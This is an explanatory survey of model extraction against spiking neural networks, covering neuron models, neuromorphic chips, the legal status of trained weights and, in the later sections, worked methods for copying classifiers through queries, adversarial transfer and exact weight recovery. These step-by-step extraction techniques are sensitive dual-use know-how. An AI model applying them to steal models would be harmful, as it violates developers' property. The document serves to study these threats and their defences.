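# Stealing Spiking Neural Networks: Model Extraction and Its Defences on Neuromorphic Hardware

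## Spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and the ways a model can be stolen

The neurons in a spiking neural network (SNN) send one another binary pulses, called spikes, over a series of time steps. Neurons in a conventional artificial neural network (ANN) pass on continuous values instead. Engineers design spiking networks mainly for neuromorphic chips, which compute mostly when spikes arrive and so need little power. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, a tutorial by Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), lists nerve implants, drones and audio sensors among their uses.

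Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a trained model's behaviour or parameters without permission. A thief can send inputs to the model and train a copy on its outputs, read the stored parameters out of a chip, or reuse a file that contains them. Developers treat trained spiking networks as property because producing them takes data, expertise and computing time. A small body of research on how to protect them has appeared since about 2023.

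### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Spiking networks are usually built from leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. The idea dates to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg with electric current and concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor, which charges under current and slowly leaks the charge.

The artificial version keeps a running sum, its membrane potential. At every time step it loses a fixed fraction of that sum and adds whatever input arrives. When the sum reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the potential drops. The discrete-time rule that Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, use for their extraction experiments is:

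V(t) = β × V(t − 1) + I(t) − θ × S(t − 1)

S(t) = 1 if V(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Here V(t) is the membrane potential at step t, I(t) is the weighted sum of the inputs at that step, θ is the threshold and S(t) is the output. The leak factor β is the fraction of the potential that remains from one step to the next, so with a β of 0.95 the potential decays by 5% per step. The last term subtracts the threshold from the potential one step after a spike, which is called "reset by subtraction".

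Moshruba and Parsa set β to 0.95 and θ to 1. Suppose that a neuron with these settings starts at zero and receives a constant input of 0.4:

- Step 1: V = 0.40, no spike.
- Step 2: V = 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.4 = 0.78, no spike.
- Step 3: V = 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.4 = 1.141, which is above 1, so the neuron spikes.
- Step 4: V = 0.95 × 1.141 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.484, no spike.

If the input continues, the neuron fires again at steps 6 and 9, which makes three spikes in ten steps. An input of 0.04 would never make it fire, because the potential levels off at 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8, where the leak removes as much as the input adds. The next layer receives only the spikes, so anyone who wants to see the potentials needs access to the running model.

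Some implementations reset the potential to zero after a spike, which in the example would give 0.40 at step 4 and discard the surplus above the threshold. Eshraghian and colleagues find that subtracting the threshold instead can make networks more accurate. They also note that several low-power products, including SynSense's Speck and Xylo chips and BrainChip's Akida, omit the leak (β = 1). This saves a multiplication at every step, but an input from ten seconds ago then counts as much as one from a second ago.

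### Getting data in and a label out

Rate encoding converts a photograph into spikes by treating each pixel's brightness, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. At every step, the encoder makes an independent random draw for each pixel and sends a spike with that probability. A pixel of 0.7 shown for 10 steps produces 7 spikes on average. The standard deviation is √(10 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 1.4, so counts of 5 or 9 are ordinary, and the count is exactly 7 in only about 27% of presentations. Over 100 steps, the same pixel gives 70 spikes on average with a standard deviation of 4.6, a much smaller error relative to the mean, but the network has to compute ten times as many steps. Because the encoder makes new draws each time, the network can return different labels for the same image, which makes it harder to learn from its answers.

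Direct encoding leaves out the random draw, so the same image always produces the same label. The network receives the unchanged value 0.7 at each of the ten steps, much as the neuron above received 0.4, and the first spiking layer converts it into spikes. Latency encoding, a less common scheme, represents brightness by timing, so a bright pixel spikes early and a dark one spikes late or never. Eshraghian and colleagues warn that converting ordinary data into spikes nearly always loses some accuracy, and in their experience rate codes lose less than latency codes.

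Some sensors, such as event cameras, need no conversion. Each pixel in an event camera, or dynamic vision sensor (DVS), works independently and reports only changes in brightness, so a motionless scene produces hardly any data. *SpikeTimer* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a recording as a four-dimensional array of zeros and ones, with dimensions for time, polarity (an ON or an OFF event), height and width. Two of the paper's test sets are standard in the field. N-MNIST is an event-camera version of the MNIST handwritten digits, and DVS128 Gesture contains 11 hand gestures recorded by an event camera under three kinds of lighting.

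A classifier usually has one output neuron per class. The simplest way to read the label is to pick the class whose neuron fired most often. Ten time steps allow only eleven different spike counts, though, so two classes can easily tie. Moshruba and Parsa instead compare the output neurons' membrane potentials at the final step, which are continuous numbers. Other designs use the neuron that fires first, or give the output neurons such a high threshold that they never fire and only accumulate potential. A user who receives only the label cannot tell which method produced it.

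### Training with surrogate gradients

To train a neural network, a program uses the gradient, the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, to adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The spike rule breaks this calculation because a slight change in potential on either side of the threshold does not change the output, so the derivative there is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps and the derivative is infinite. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along the path from the error back to the weight, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

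A surrogate gradient is a smooth stand-in for the missing derivative. The network still spikes by the hard rule when it computes an answer. Only when the program works backwards from the error does it use the slope of some smooth curve in place of the step. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, gave an early introduction to the method, and it is now the most common way to train a spiking network directly. In snnTorch, the software library of Eshraghian and colleagues, the default slope is

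(1/π) × 1/(1 + (πx)²)

where x is the distance of the potential from the threshold. For the neuron in the example this gives 0.07 at a potential of 0.40, 0.22 at 0.78 and 0.27 at 1.141. Weights that feed a neuron near its threshold therefore get a strong learning signal. Eshraghian and colleagues admit that they have no idea why this particular curve works so well.

A neuron whose potential stays far below the threshold gets almost no signal and may stay silent permanently. These *dead neurons* are still a problem. *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes it for the same type of neuron, with a leak factor of 0.9. Developers can avoid the derivative by training a conventional network and converting it into a spiking one, or by using local learning rules that adjust a weight according to the relative timing of the spikes on either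 side of it.

A surrogate model, which is unrelated to a surrogate gradient, is the copy that an attacker trains on the outputs of the stolen model (the target).

### What a neuromorphic chip does differently

A conventional processor moves data back and forth between its arithmetic units and a separate main memory. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, identify this traffic as a main reason why energy use rises so steeply with system size. Neuromorphic chips place the memory for the weights next to the circuits that use them, or even do the arithmetic in the memory cells. They also do less arithmetic. Because a spike is always 1, the chip can add the weight to the neuron's potential without multiplying, and it adds nothing where no spike arrives.

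The chips in use in 2026 differ enormously in size:

- Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip, has 128 cores and room for about a million neurons. It typically draws around 1 W, according to *Neuromorphic Dedispersion for Fast Radio Burst Detection* (2026). Hala Point, a machine that Intel deployed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.
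- SpiNNaker2 has 152 small processor cores that run the neuron model as software. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report more than 150,000 neurons per chip and a baseline power below 250 mW. The company SpiNNcloud Systems sells it.
- SynSense's Xylo 2 has only 1,000 neurons, by the count in *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026).
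- BrainChip's Akida family is for wearables and other embedded devices. In September 2026 BrainChip (2026) launched a card with its AKD1500 chip that fits into an ordinary desktop computer.

The energy advantage depends on the workload. Katti and colleagues put SpiNNaker2 at 6.4 trillion operations per second per watt, slightly more than the 5.65 they give for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Scholze and colleagues, who built the chip, report at most 2.7 when it runs conventional networks with 8-bit numbers. Neuromorphic hardware works best with a sensor that is quiet most of the time, which is why Katti and colleagues expect it in small devices and robots sooner than in data centres.

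Most neuromorphic chips run networks that developers have trained on graphics processors or other ordinary hardware, so a thief could look for the weights in the developer's files or in any customer's device. The type of memory determines whether the weights stay on the chip when the power is off. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 use SRAM, which loses its contents, but some research designs store weights in resistive memory (RRAM), which keeps them.

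### Three kinds of access

Security researchers classify attackers by what they can access. A black-box attacker sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker also sees its weights and internal states. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, add a grey-box attacker with partial knowledge, for example of the hardware but not the parameters. The same terms describe how much access an owner has to a suspected copy of their model.

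An attacker with only query access sends inputs to a model and collects its answers. In Moshruba and Parsa's experiments, this attacker can make 102,400 queries and sees only the predicted label, without confidence scores. Yang and colleagues consider a company that sells a spiking model as a paid online service. Someone who gains illicit access can offer the service to others for free or at a reduced price without copying the model. An attacker who wants to be independent of the company can use the service's answers to train a surrogate model.

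A copy is also useful to people who have no interest in the product. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft, which has an economic motive, from reconnaissance, in which the copy is used to prepare another attack. An attacker with only black-box access to the target cannot compute its gradients, but has white-box access to the copy, or surrogate model, and can compute the gradients there. The attacker uses them to craft adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong label, and then tries these on the target. A copy can also help with membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. A copy made for a competing product should give correct labels even where the target is wrong, while one made for reconnaissance should reproduce the target's mistakes.

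An attacker who physically possesses a device has more options. Moshruba and Parsa point out that the owner of a device can query it unmonitored, whereas a cloud provider can watch for suspicious queries. The owner can also attack the hardware. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SNNGX*, assume an attacker who opens a chip with resistive memory, probes its circuits and reads the weights, even with the power off. The attacker can then load the weights onto another neuromorphic chip and sell it. A less invasive method is to measure a side channel, such as the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, and infer the parameters from it. An attacker who recovers all the weights by either method goes from black-box to white-box access.

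Someone who holds a model's weight file has white-box access from the start, and may have obtained the file legitimately. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) considers an owner who releases a trained model as a checkpoint file for others to build on. A dishonest recipient wants to reuse or redistribute the model without revealing its origin. This attacker can train it further on new data (fine-tuning), delete some of its weights (pruning), store them with fewer bits (quantisation), or replace the output layers and keep the rest. The obstacle is a watermark, a secret response the owner has built into the model to recognise copies. The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the watermark works, but not the secret key.

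Real attackers can hold more than one of these positions, and Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with both query access and access to applications on edge devices. Published studies disagree more about what a thief can do after the theft. Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the private training data and cannot retrain the stolen parameters, citing data-protection law and trade secrecy in support. Riaño and colleagues assume that the attacker can fine-tune at will. The second assumption is safer because data-protection law is a weak barrier to someone willing to cut open a chip and sell the model on it, and a thief without the original training data may still be able to collect similar examples and retrain on those.

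## Why trained spiking networks are treated as intellectual property

Researchers who design protection for spiking networks justify it mainly by the resources needed to build the networks. In *Watermarking Neuromorphic Brains*, Poursiami, Alouani and Parsa (2024) list large data sets, expert knowledge and long computing times, and warn that owners could lose money if someone copies the result. Wong and colleagues, who have medical uses such as epilepsy detection and brain-computer interfaces in mind, add that neuromorphic training data is scarce and that spiking networks are hard to train. Yang and colleagues stress the expense of collecting data with event cameras or physiological sensors, and how easily an attacker can access a model on an edge device.

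### How strong the economic case is

Building any neural network takes expertise and computing time, but the spiking networks in this literature are small by current standards. Poursiami and colleagues ran their experiments on a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The largest model that Riaño and colleagues watermark, a language model called SpikeGPT, has 215.4 million parameters. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* cites a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5, but nobody seems to have published a development cost for a spiking network.

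The scarcity of data is a better argument, but its strength depends on the data. DVS128 Gesture has only 1,176 training recordings, against 60,000 training images in MNIST. However, the recordings show 29 people making hand gestures, so a competitor could film a similar set without great expense, and anyone can download the original. Researchers can also make event data by showing ordinary pictures to an event camera, as they did for N-MNIST. Recordings from epilepsy patients are much harder to replace, because they require a hospital, patients' consent and labelling by specialists, but they are just as scarce for someone who trains a conventional network.

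The difficulty of training is particular to spiking networks, but surrogate gradients and conversion from conventional networks have reduced it.

The most convincing reason is that the buyer physically holds the device. Phones that run conventional models have the same weakness, but small devices are the main market for neuromorphic chips, while the most expensive conventional models stay in data centres. Yang and colleagues point out that a company can control who queries its server, but that this control is useless once someone has the model.

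There is little evidence on whether an exposed spiking network is worth stealing. No theft of such a network, and no price paid for one, seems to have become public. The case for protection is based on costs and an analogy with conventional networks.

### Trade secrets and the right to take a product apart

Trade secret law fits trained weights better than any other branch of intellectual property law. *§1839. Definitions*, in the United States Code (2021), allows almost any technical or business information, including formulas and code, to be a trade secret under US federal law. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the European Union similarly requires that the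 information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The unpublished weights of a useful network can meet both definitions.

An employee who sells the weight file or an intruder who copies it from a server therefore breaks the law in both the US and the EU. So does a company that acquires the weights from such a person and has reason to know where they came from. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also covers infringing goods, so a company that knowingly imports or sells devices loaded with stolen weights would be liable in the EU.

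The United States Code expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, so someone who buys a device and takes it apart is in a much better legal position than someone who obtains the secret improperly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136. Defenses* quotes a statement from the congressional debate that replicating a lawfully accessed secret "should be fine" if it violates no copyright or patent. However, the manual adds that a defendant who obtained the secret improperly cannot use the defence by arguing that reverse engineering would have revealed it anyway.

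EU law is similar. Article 3 of the EU directive permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is on the market or lawfully in someone's possession, unless the person has a valid legal duty to refrain. A sales contract can create such a duty, but according to the directive's preamble, national law may limit what these contracts can forbid.

These rules apply to the attacker whom Wong and colleagues describe, who opens a chip and reads the weights from its memory. Trade secret law in the US and the EU probably allows this if the attacker bought the chip in a shop and agreed to no terms. It does not allow it if the attacker stole the chip or had promised the maker not to examine it. The form of copying most closely tied to neuromorphic hardware may therefore be lawful, at least until the buyer starts to sell copies and other laws apply.

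### Copyright, patents and unfair competition

Copyright, the obvious protection against the sale of copies, may not apply to weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts could regard a model's parameters as purely functional, which would exclude them from copyright. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) distinguishes the software that trains and runs a model, which copyright can protect as a computer program, from the mathematical method, which it cannot. The weights fall between the two. Nobody has settled whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes a developer the author of the resulting weights.

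The same paper also considers the possibility that weights are a compressed version of the training data. Anyone with copyright in the data would then also have a claim on the weights. This could help a developer who compiled a specialised set of recordings, because such collections are more likely to qualify for protection as collective works. But if a developer trained on a hospital's collection, the hospital might have a claim on the model.

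In China, a developer has won legal protection for a model's weights, although the court rejected its copyright claim. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes the ruling of 31 March 2025, believed to be the country's first on the question. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had used artists' hand-drawn characters and corresponding real-life data to train a model that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters in real time. A rival company, Yiruike, later added a similar effect to its app B612. The court found the two models' architecture and the data in their convolutional layers nearly identical, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. The court upheld the verdict against Yiruike for unfair competition because Douyin had invested heavily in its model and gained a market advantage from it.

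The Douyin case is the closest precedent for a stolen spiking network, since it concerns a specialised model in a consumer product and a competitor that reused the model's actual parameters. Courts elsewhere need not follow it. The preamble to the European Union directive acknowledges that makers of products that are easy to reverse-engineer can suffer "parasitic copying". However, the directive leaves such copying to national unfair competition laws, and only some countries apply those laws to it.

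Patents protect inventions, such as a neuron circuit or a training method, in exchange for publishing them. A chip patent does not normally cover the values, such as weights, that a customer stores on the chip. Cloning the chip would infringe the patent, but loading stolen weights onto chips bought from the manufacturer probably would not. Patents on network designs are also hard to use against a surrogate model. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a 2026 post from the intellectual-property blog IPKat, explains that the patent owner would probably have to prove that the copy's internal design falls within the patent's claims. Similar behaviour is not enough, and an attacker can choose a different architecture for the surrogate.

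### Contracts and copying through outputs

Companies that sell access to models try to fill these gaps with contracts. Henderson and Lemley collected the terms of eight providers. Google, for example, forbade users of its Gemini models to "extract or replicate the underlying models", and OpenAI forbade users to develop competing models with the output. Henderson and Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce such terms. Federal copyright law can override a state-law contract claim if the contract forbids copying something that copyright leaves free, and a ban on competing products may conflict with antitrust law. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user posts a model's answers online, a competitor who never accepted the terms can train on them. Makers of neuromorphic devices would face a similar problem with second-hand buyers. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, in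 late 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under these terms.

The disputes since then have concerned large language models and *distillation*, the industry's word for training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to six companies and to models from several American developers. Their joint advisory describes a grey market of intermediaries that hide who is sending the queries. Computer Weekly reports that Google calls such copying "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft".

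Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, disagrees with that label. Distillers do not take the code or weights, and ordinary outputs are hardly secret because anyone with an account can obtain them. The best counterargument is that mass querying reveals more than any normal customer would learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass collection of insurance quotes that were individually public. Sokhansanj considers the case a poor match because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

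Direct tests in court have been inconclusive. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law noted a suit of 26 February 2025 alleging that extracting data from a generative AI system misappropriated trade secrets. Sokhansanj mentions a trade secret claim over jailbreaking (using prompts to defeat a model's safeguards) that the parties settled before a court could rule on the merits.

Sokhansanj sees better prospects in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a provider's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act, but using false accounts to regain access after the provider has cut it off might be.

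Congress is considering a more direct remedy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have the government identify and punish foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks". The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, agrees that existing law is probably too weak against state-backed campaigns but objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on terms-of-service violations.

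Little of this would help a company whose spiking network runs on a device the customer has. The customer can query the network without an account, so the company has no access to cut off and there is no use of a false identity to prosecute. A bill aimed at foreign organisations would not apply to a domestic competitor either.

### Secrecy and proof

To rely on trade secret law, an owner must take "reasonable measures" to guard the secret. Encrypting the weights, as Wong and colleagues propose, is evidence of such measures even if a skilled attacker could eventually defeat the encryption. If a company leaves the weights unprotected in memory that keeps its contents without power, an opponent could argue that it took no such measures. The company could reply that the weights are not readily ascertainable, because reading the chip takes specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam to cut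 through the packaging.

Publishing the weights ends their secrecy, so an owner who releases a checkpoint for others to build on, as in the case Riaño and colleagues consider, can rely only on its licence. Henderson and Lemley point out that a traditional open-source licence depends on copyright in the thing licensed. If copyright does not cover the weights, the owner might prove beyond doubt that a rival's model derives from the checkpoint and still have no right to stop the rival.

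Even owners with enforceable rights can struggle to prove that someone violated them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden argues that if developers cannot explain how particular inputs shape a model's outputs, plaintiffs will struggle to show that a particular secret went into the model.

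Douyin could prove its case by comparing layers because the parameters in the two models were nearly the same. That method fails against a surrogate model, whose weights come from a separate training run, so the owner has to look for evidence in the model's behaviour instead. A watermark can supply this evidence if it survives the copying. The owner must also show that the watermark's secret response existed before the dispute, since a dishonest claimant could study someone else's published model and invent a "watermark" that fits it. Riaño and colleagues therefore have the owner register a timestamped cryptographic record of the watermark key before releasing the model.

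## How a model is copied through queries

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can either calculate the model's parameters from those outputs or train a surrogate model on them. Calculation gives a more exact copy, but it works only on networks whose mathematical form the attacker knows how to exploit, while training works on almost any classifier.

### Solving for the weights

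Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the sum z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that anyone who receives p can compute z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias.

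For a model with two inputs, three queries are enough:

| Query | Returned p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ + b = −1 |

The bias is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. Copying such a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy the two-class models they attacked, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices at the time. With 650 queries over 70 seconds, they also copied a handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained in their own account on Amazon's online service.

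Hidden layers make the equations too complicated to solve by algebra. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues searched for a solution by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. With 11,125 queries, the copy gave the same label as the target on 99.96% of test inputs.

### When the model returns only labels

If the two-input model returns only labels, the query (1, 0) gives class 1 and (0, 1) gives class 0. The attacker learns that w₁ + b is positive and w₂ + b is negative, but weights of 5 and −0.2 would fit these labels just as well. No number of queries can distinguish weights of 10 and −10 from weights of 1 and −1, because both pairs give the same label for every input and differ only in the probabilities they produce.

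The attacker can still find the line where the label changes, and a copy needs only that line to give the same labels. The point (1, 0) is in class 1 and (0, 2) is in class 0, so the line passes between them. The midpoint (0.5, 1) is in class 0, so the line lies between the midpoint and (1, 0). Each further query halves the gap, and 20 queries narrow it to about a millionth of its original length. A second search elsewhere finds another point on the line, and two points determine it. For a model with d inputs, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) puts the number of queries on the order of d × log(1/ε), where ε is the error the attacker will accept.

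Searches of this kind took Tramèr and colleagues about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. They then tried a method that trains a model on the answers received so far, queries the points where that model is least certain, and trains it again. With 827 queries on average, this method produced a copy that matched the target on over 99% of inputs. Withholding the probabilities made the theft more expensive, but 827 queries would still have cost less than a dollar.

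### The extraction loop

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe a general procedure that covers most attacks of this type:

1. Collect a few seed inputs, such as ten photographs of each class.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train the surrogate model on the inputs and answers.
4. Make new inputs by altering those already labelled.
5. Send the new inputs to the target, add the answers to the training data and return to step 3, until the query budget runs out.

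Most attacks use the surrogate's gradients in step 4 to choose informative inputs.

Moshruba and Parsa's attacker starts with 100 seed inputs, ten for each of ten classes. An attack that makes one new input from every labelled one doubles the collection each round, so after ten rounds it has used the whole budget of 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 queries. Half of these queries are made in the last round, too late for their answers to help choose better queries.

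Other attacks add queries faster. An attack that makes nine variants of each newly added input uses 100 + 900 + 8,100 + 72,900 = 82,000 queries in three rounds and the remaining 20,400 in a fourth.

### Four rules for making new queries

Moshruba and Parsa test four label-only attacks that differ mainly in step 4. In the formulas below, O(x) is the target's label for input x, and F is the surrogate. The loss L is large when F gives a low probability to the specified label. ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, and its sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel.

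The Papernot attack, named after Nicolas Papernot, takes a single step:

x′ = x + λ × sign(∇L(F(x), O(x)))

With the usual λ of 0.1, a pixel of 0.40 changes to either 0.50 or 0.30, whichever makes the surrogate less confident of the target's label. This moves the image closer to the surrogate's decision boundary, where the target's answer is most likely to correct the surrogate.

N I-FGSM (non-targeted iterative fast gradient sign method) divides the move into n smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each:

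x(j + 1) = clip[x(j) + (ε/n) × sign(∇L(F(x(j)), O(x)))]

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Moshruba and Parsa use five steps and an ε of 8/255, or about 0.03.

T-RND I-FGSM picks a random class t other than the target's label and moves towards it:

x(j + 1) = clip[x(j) − (ε/n) × sign(∇L(F(x(j)), t))]

Because of the minus sign, the step raises the surrogate's confidence in class t. Juuti and colleagues introduced the random choice of class because non-targeted steps move toward the nearest other class. In a test on two-dimensional data with three classes, the non-targeted version produced overlapping points after the first step, which revealed nothing new about the target. Choosing the class at random spreads the queries over more of the target's boundaries.

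COLOR uses no gradients. It adds the same amount to every pixel of a colour channel c:

x′(c) = x(c) + λ × s(c), where s(c) is randomly +1 or −1

The attack makes four variants of each image. A colour photograph has three channels and therefore eight possible variants, but a greyscale image has only two, one brighter and one darker, so some of its four must be duplicates.

### Measuring the copy

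Jagielski and colleagues separate two measures of success. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the surrogate gives the correct label. Agreement, which they call fidelity, is the share for which it gives the target's label, right or wrong:

agreement = (number of inputs with F(x) = O(x)) ÷ (number of inputs)

Suppose a target labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A surrogate that agrees with it on 90 of them can have an accuracy anywhere from 70%, if the target was right on all ten disagreements, to 90%, if the surrogate was. A perfect classifier would agree with the target on only 80 images.

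Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Juuti and colleagues tested a method from Tramèr and colleagues that queries only synthetic points, starting with random ones. Random inputs look like static, and almost no user sends them. On these inputs, the method's surrogate agreed with a handwritten-digit classifier more often than the other methods' surrogates did, but on real digits it agreed only 6.3% of the time.

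Another measure is how well adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate transfer to the target model. Non-targeted transfer is the share of examples that change the target model's label to any other class, while targeted transfer is the share that change it to a class the attacker chose in advance. Targeted transfer is harder because the surrogate must have learned which class lies across each decision boundary.

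As a baseline, Juuti and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits, and 7.5% changed label and 1.0% changed to the chosen class. With changes of the same size made by running I-FGSM on a Papernot surrogate, the figures were 57.4% and 12.2%.

### What the four attacks achieve

On MNIST, Juuti and colleagues compared the rules at the same step size with about 102,400 queries. The one-step non-targeted rule used in the Papernot attack reached 96.0% agreement. N I-FGSM and T-RND I-FGSM were within a percentage point of that, while COLOR was seven points lower. In Moshruba and Parsa's experiments on a conventional target, the gradient rules seem to differ more, with 87.0% for N I-FGSM, 96.1% for Papernot and 98.4% for T-RND I-FGSM. However, Moshruba and Parsa let T-RND I-FGSM change each pixel eight times as much as N I-FGSM, so the difference may come from the step size.

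No rule is best for every purpose. For a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, Juuti and colleagues obtained these results with 110,880 queries (their agreement score gives every class equal importance):

| Attack | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| T-RND I-FGSM | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| COLOR | 62.5% | 27.5% |

Although COLOR produced the best substitute for the classifier, that substitute was the least effective for attacking it. COLOR imitates the wide variation in brightness and contrast among photographs of signs, but it does not search for class boundaries.

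All four attacks did badly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Moshruba and Parsa found that the extracted models agreed with a conventional target on 22.6% to 30.7% of images, where always guessing the same class would score about 10%. Ten seeds per class are probably too few to represent animals and vehicles, and thousands of altered copies of those seeds add little variety.

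Real images raise agreement far more per query than synthetic ones. Using only real digits, 50 per class, Juuti and colleagues reached 93% agreement on MNIST with just 500 queries. In their tests, returning full probabilities instead of labels raised agreement by at most three percentage points but increased targeted transfer on traffic signs from 25% to 35%. Withholding probabilities therefore does little to stop someone from building a working substitute, but somewhat more to stop someone from fooling the target.

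### Unrelated pictures and no pictures

An attacker who lacks images suited to the target's task can use unrelated ones. Copycat CNN (2018) and Knockoff Nets (2019) query the target with large numbers of natural images and train the surrogate on the answers. An animal classifier has to assign some label to a photograph of a bus, and that label gives information about how the classifier treats edges, colours and textures. In Jagielski and colleagues' classification, Copycat CNN needs only labels and aims at both accuracy and agreement, while Knockoff Nets uses probabilities and aims at accuracy.

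In these attacks, the attacker needs no gradients to choose queries and can collect all the pictures in advance. But the surrogate learns little about a class that the victim model rarely assigns to those pictures. An attacker copying a model for event cameras would also have far fewer recordings to choose from than there are public photographs.

Jagielski and colleagues used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a classifier trained on a billion private ones. *ES Attack* (2020) uses no real images and generates its queries from random noise. Its surrogate reached 80.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It had access to the target's output probabilities and a much larger budget (300,000 queries in the first five rounds of its MNIST attack), but the result suggests that the four label-only attacks had low agreement on CIFAR-10 because of limits in the attacks rather than any strength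 of the target.

Even the best training does not produce an identical copy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the target's training data and settings, yet the copy agreed with the target at most 93.4% of the time. Two training runs start from different random weights, so they produce somewhat different networks. Easy tasks such as MNIST leave less room for disagreement.

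### Exact recovery from ReLU networks

An attacker who wants an identical copy has to calculate the weights. The best-studied targets are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of their inputs plus a bias. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off and bends the graph. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses these bends to recover the parameters of several networks up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

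A network with a single hidden neuron shows the principle:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

The attacker sets x₂ to 0 and queries x₁ = 0, 0.5 and 1, which return 0, 1.5 and 4.5. On a straight line the middle answer would be 2.25, so the output must bend somewhere in between. The same test on each half places the bend between 0 and 0.5, and more halving narrows it down to 0.25. The output is flat below 0.25, and above it rises by 6 per unit of x₁ and falls by 3 per unit of x₂, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. Because the weighted sum is zero at the bend, weights of 2 and −1 imply a bias of −0.5.

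The attacker cannot tell whether the weights are 2 and −1 with an output weight of 3, or 6 and −3 with an output weight of 1, because the two networks give the same answer to every query. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the answers either. Exact recovery therefore means recovering the weights up to rescaling and reordering, which is called "functionally equivalent" extraction.

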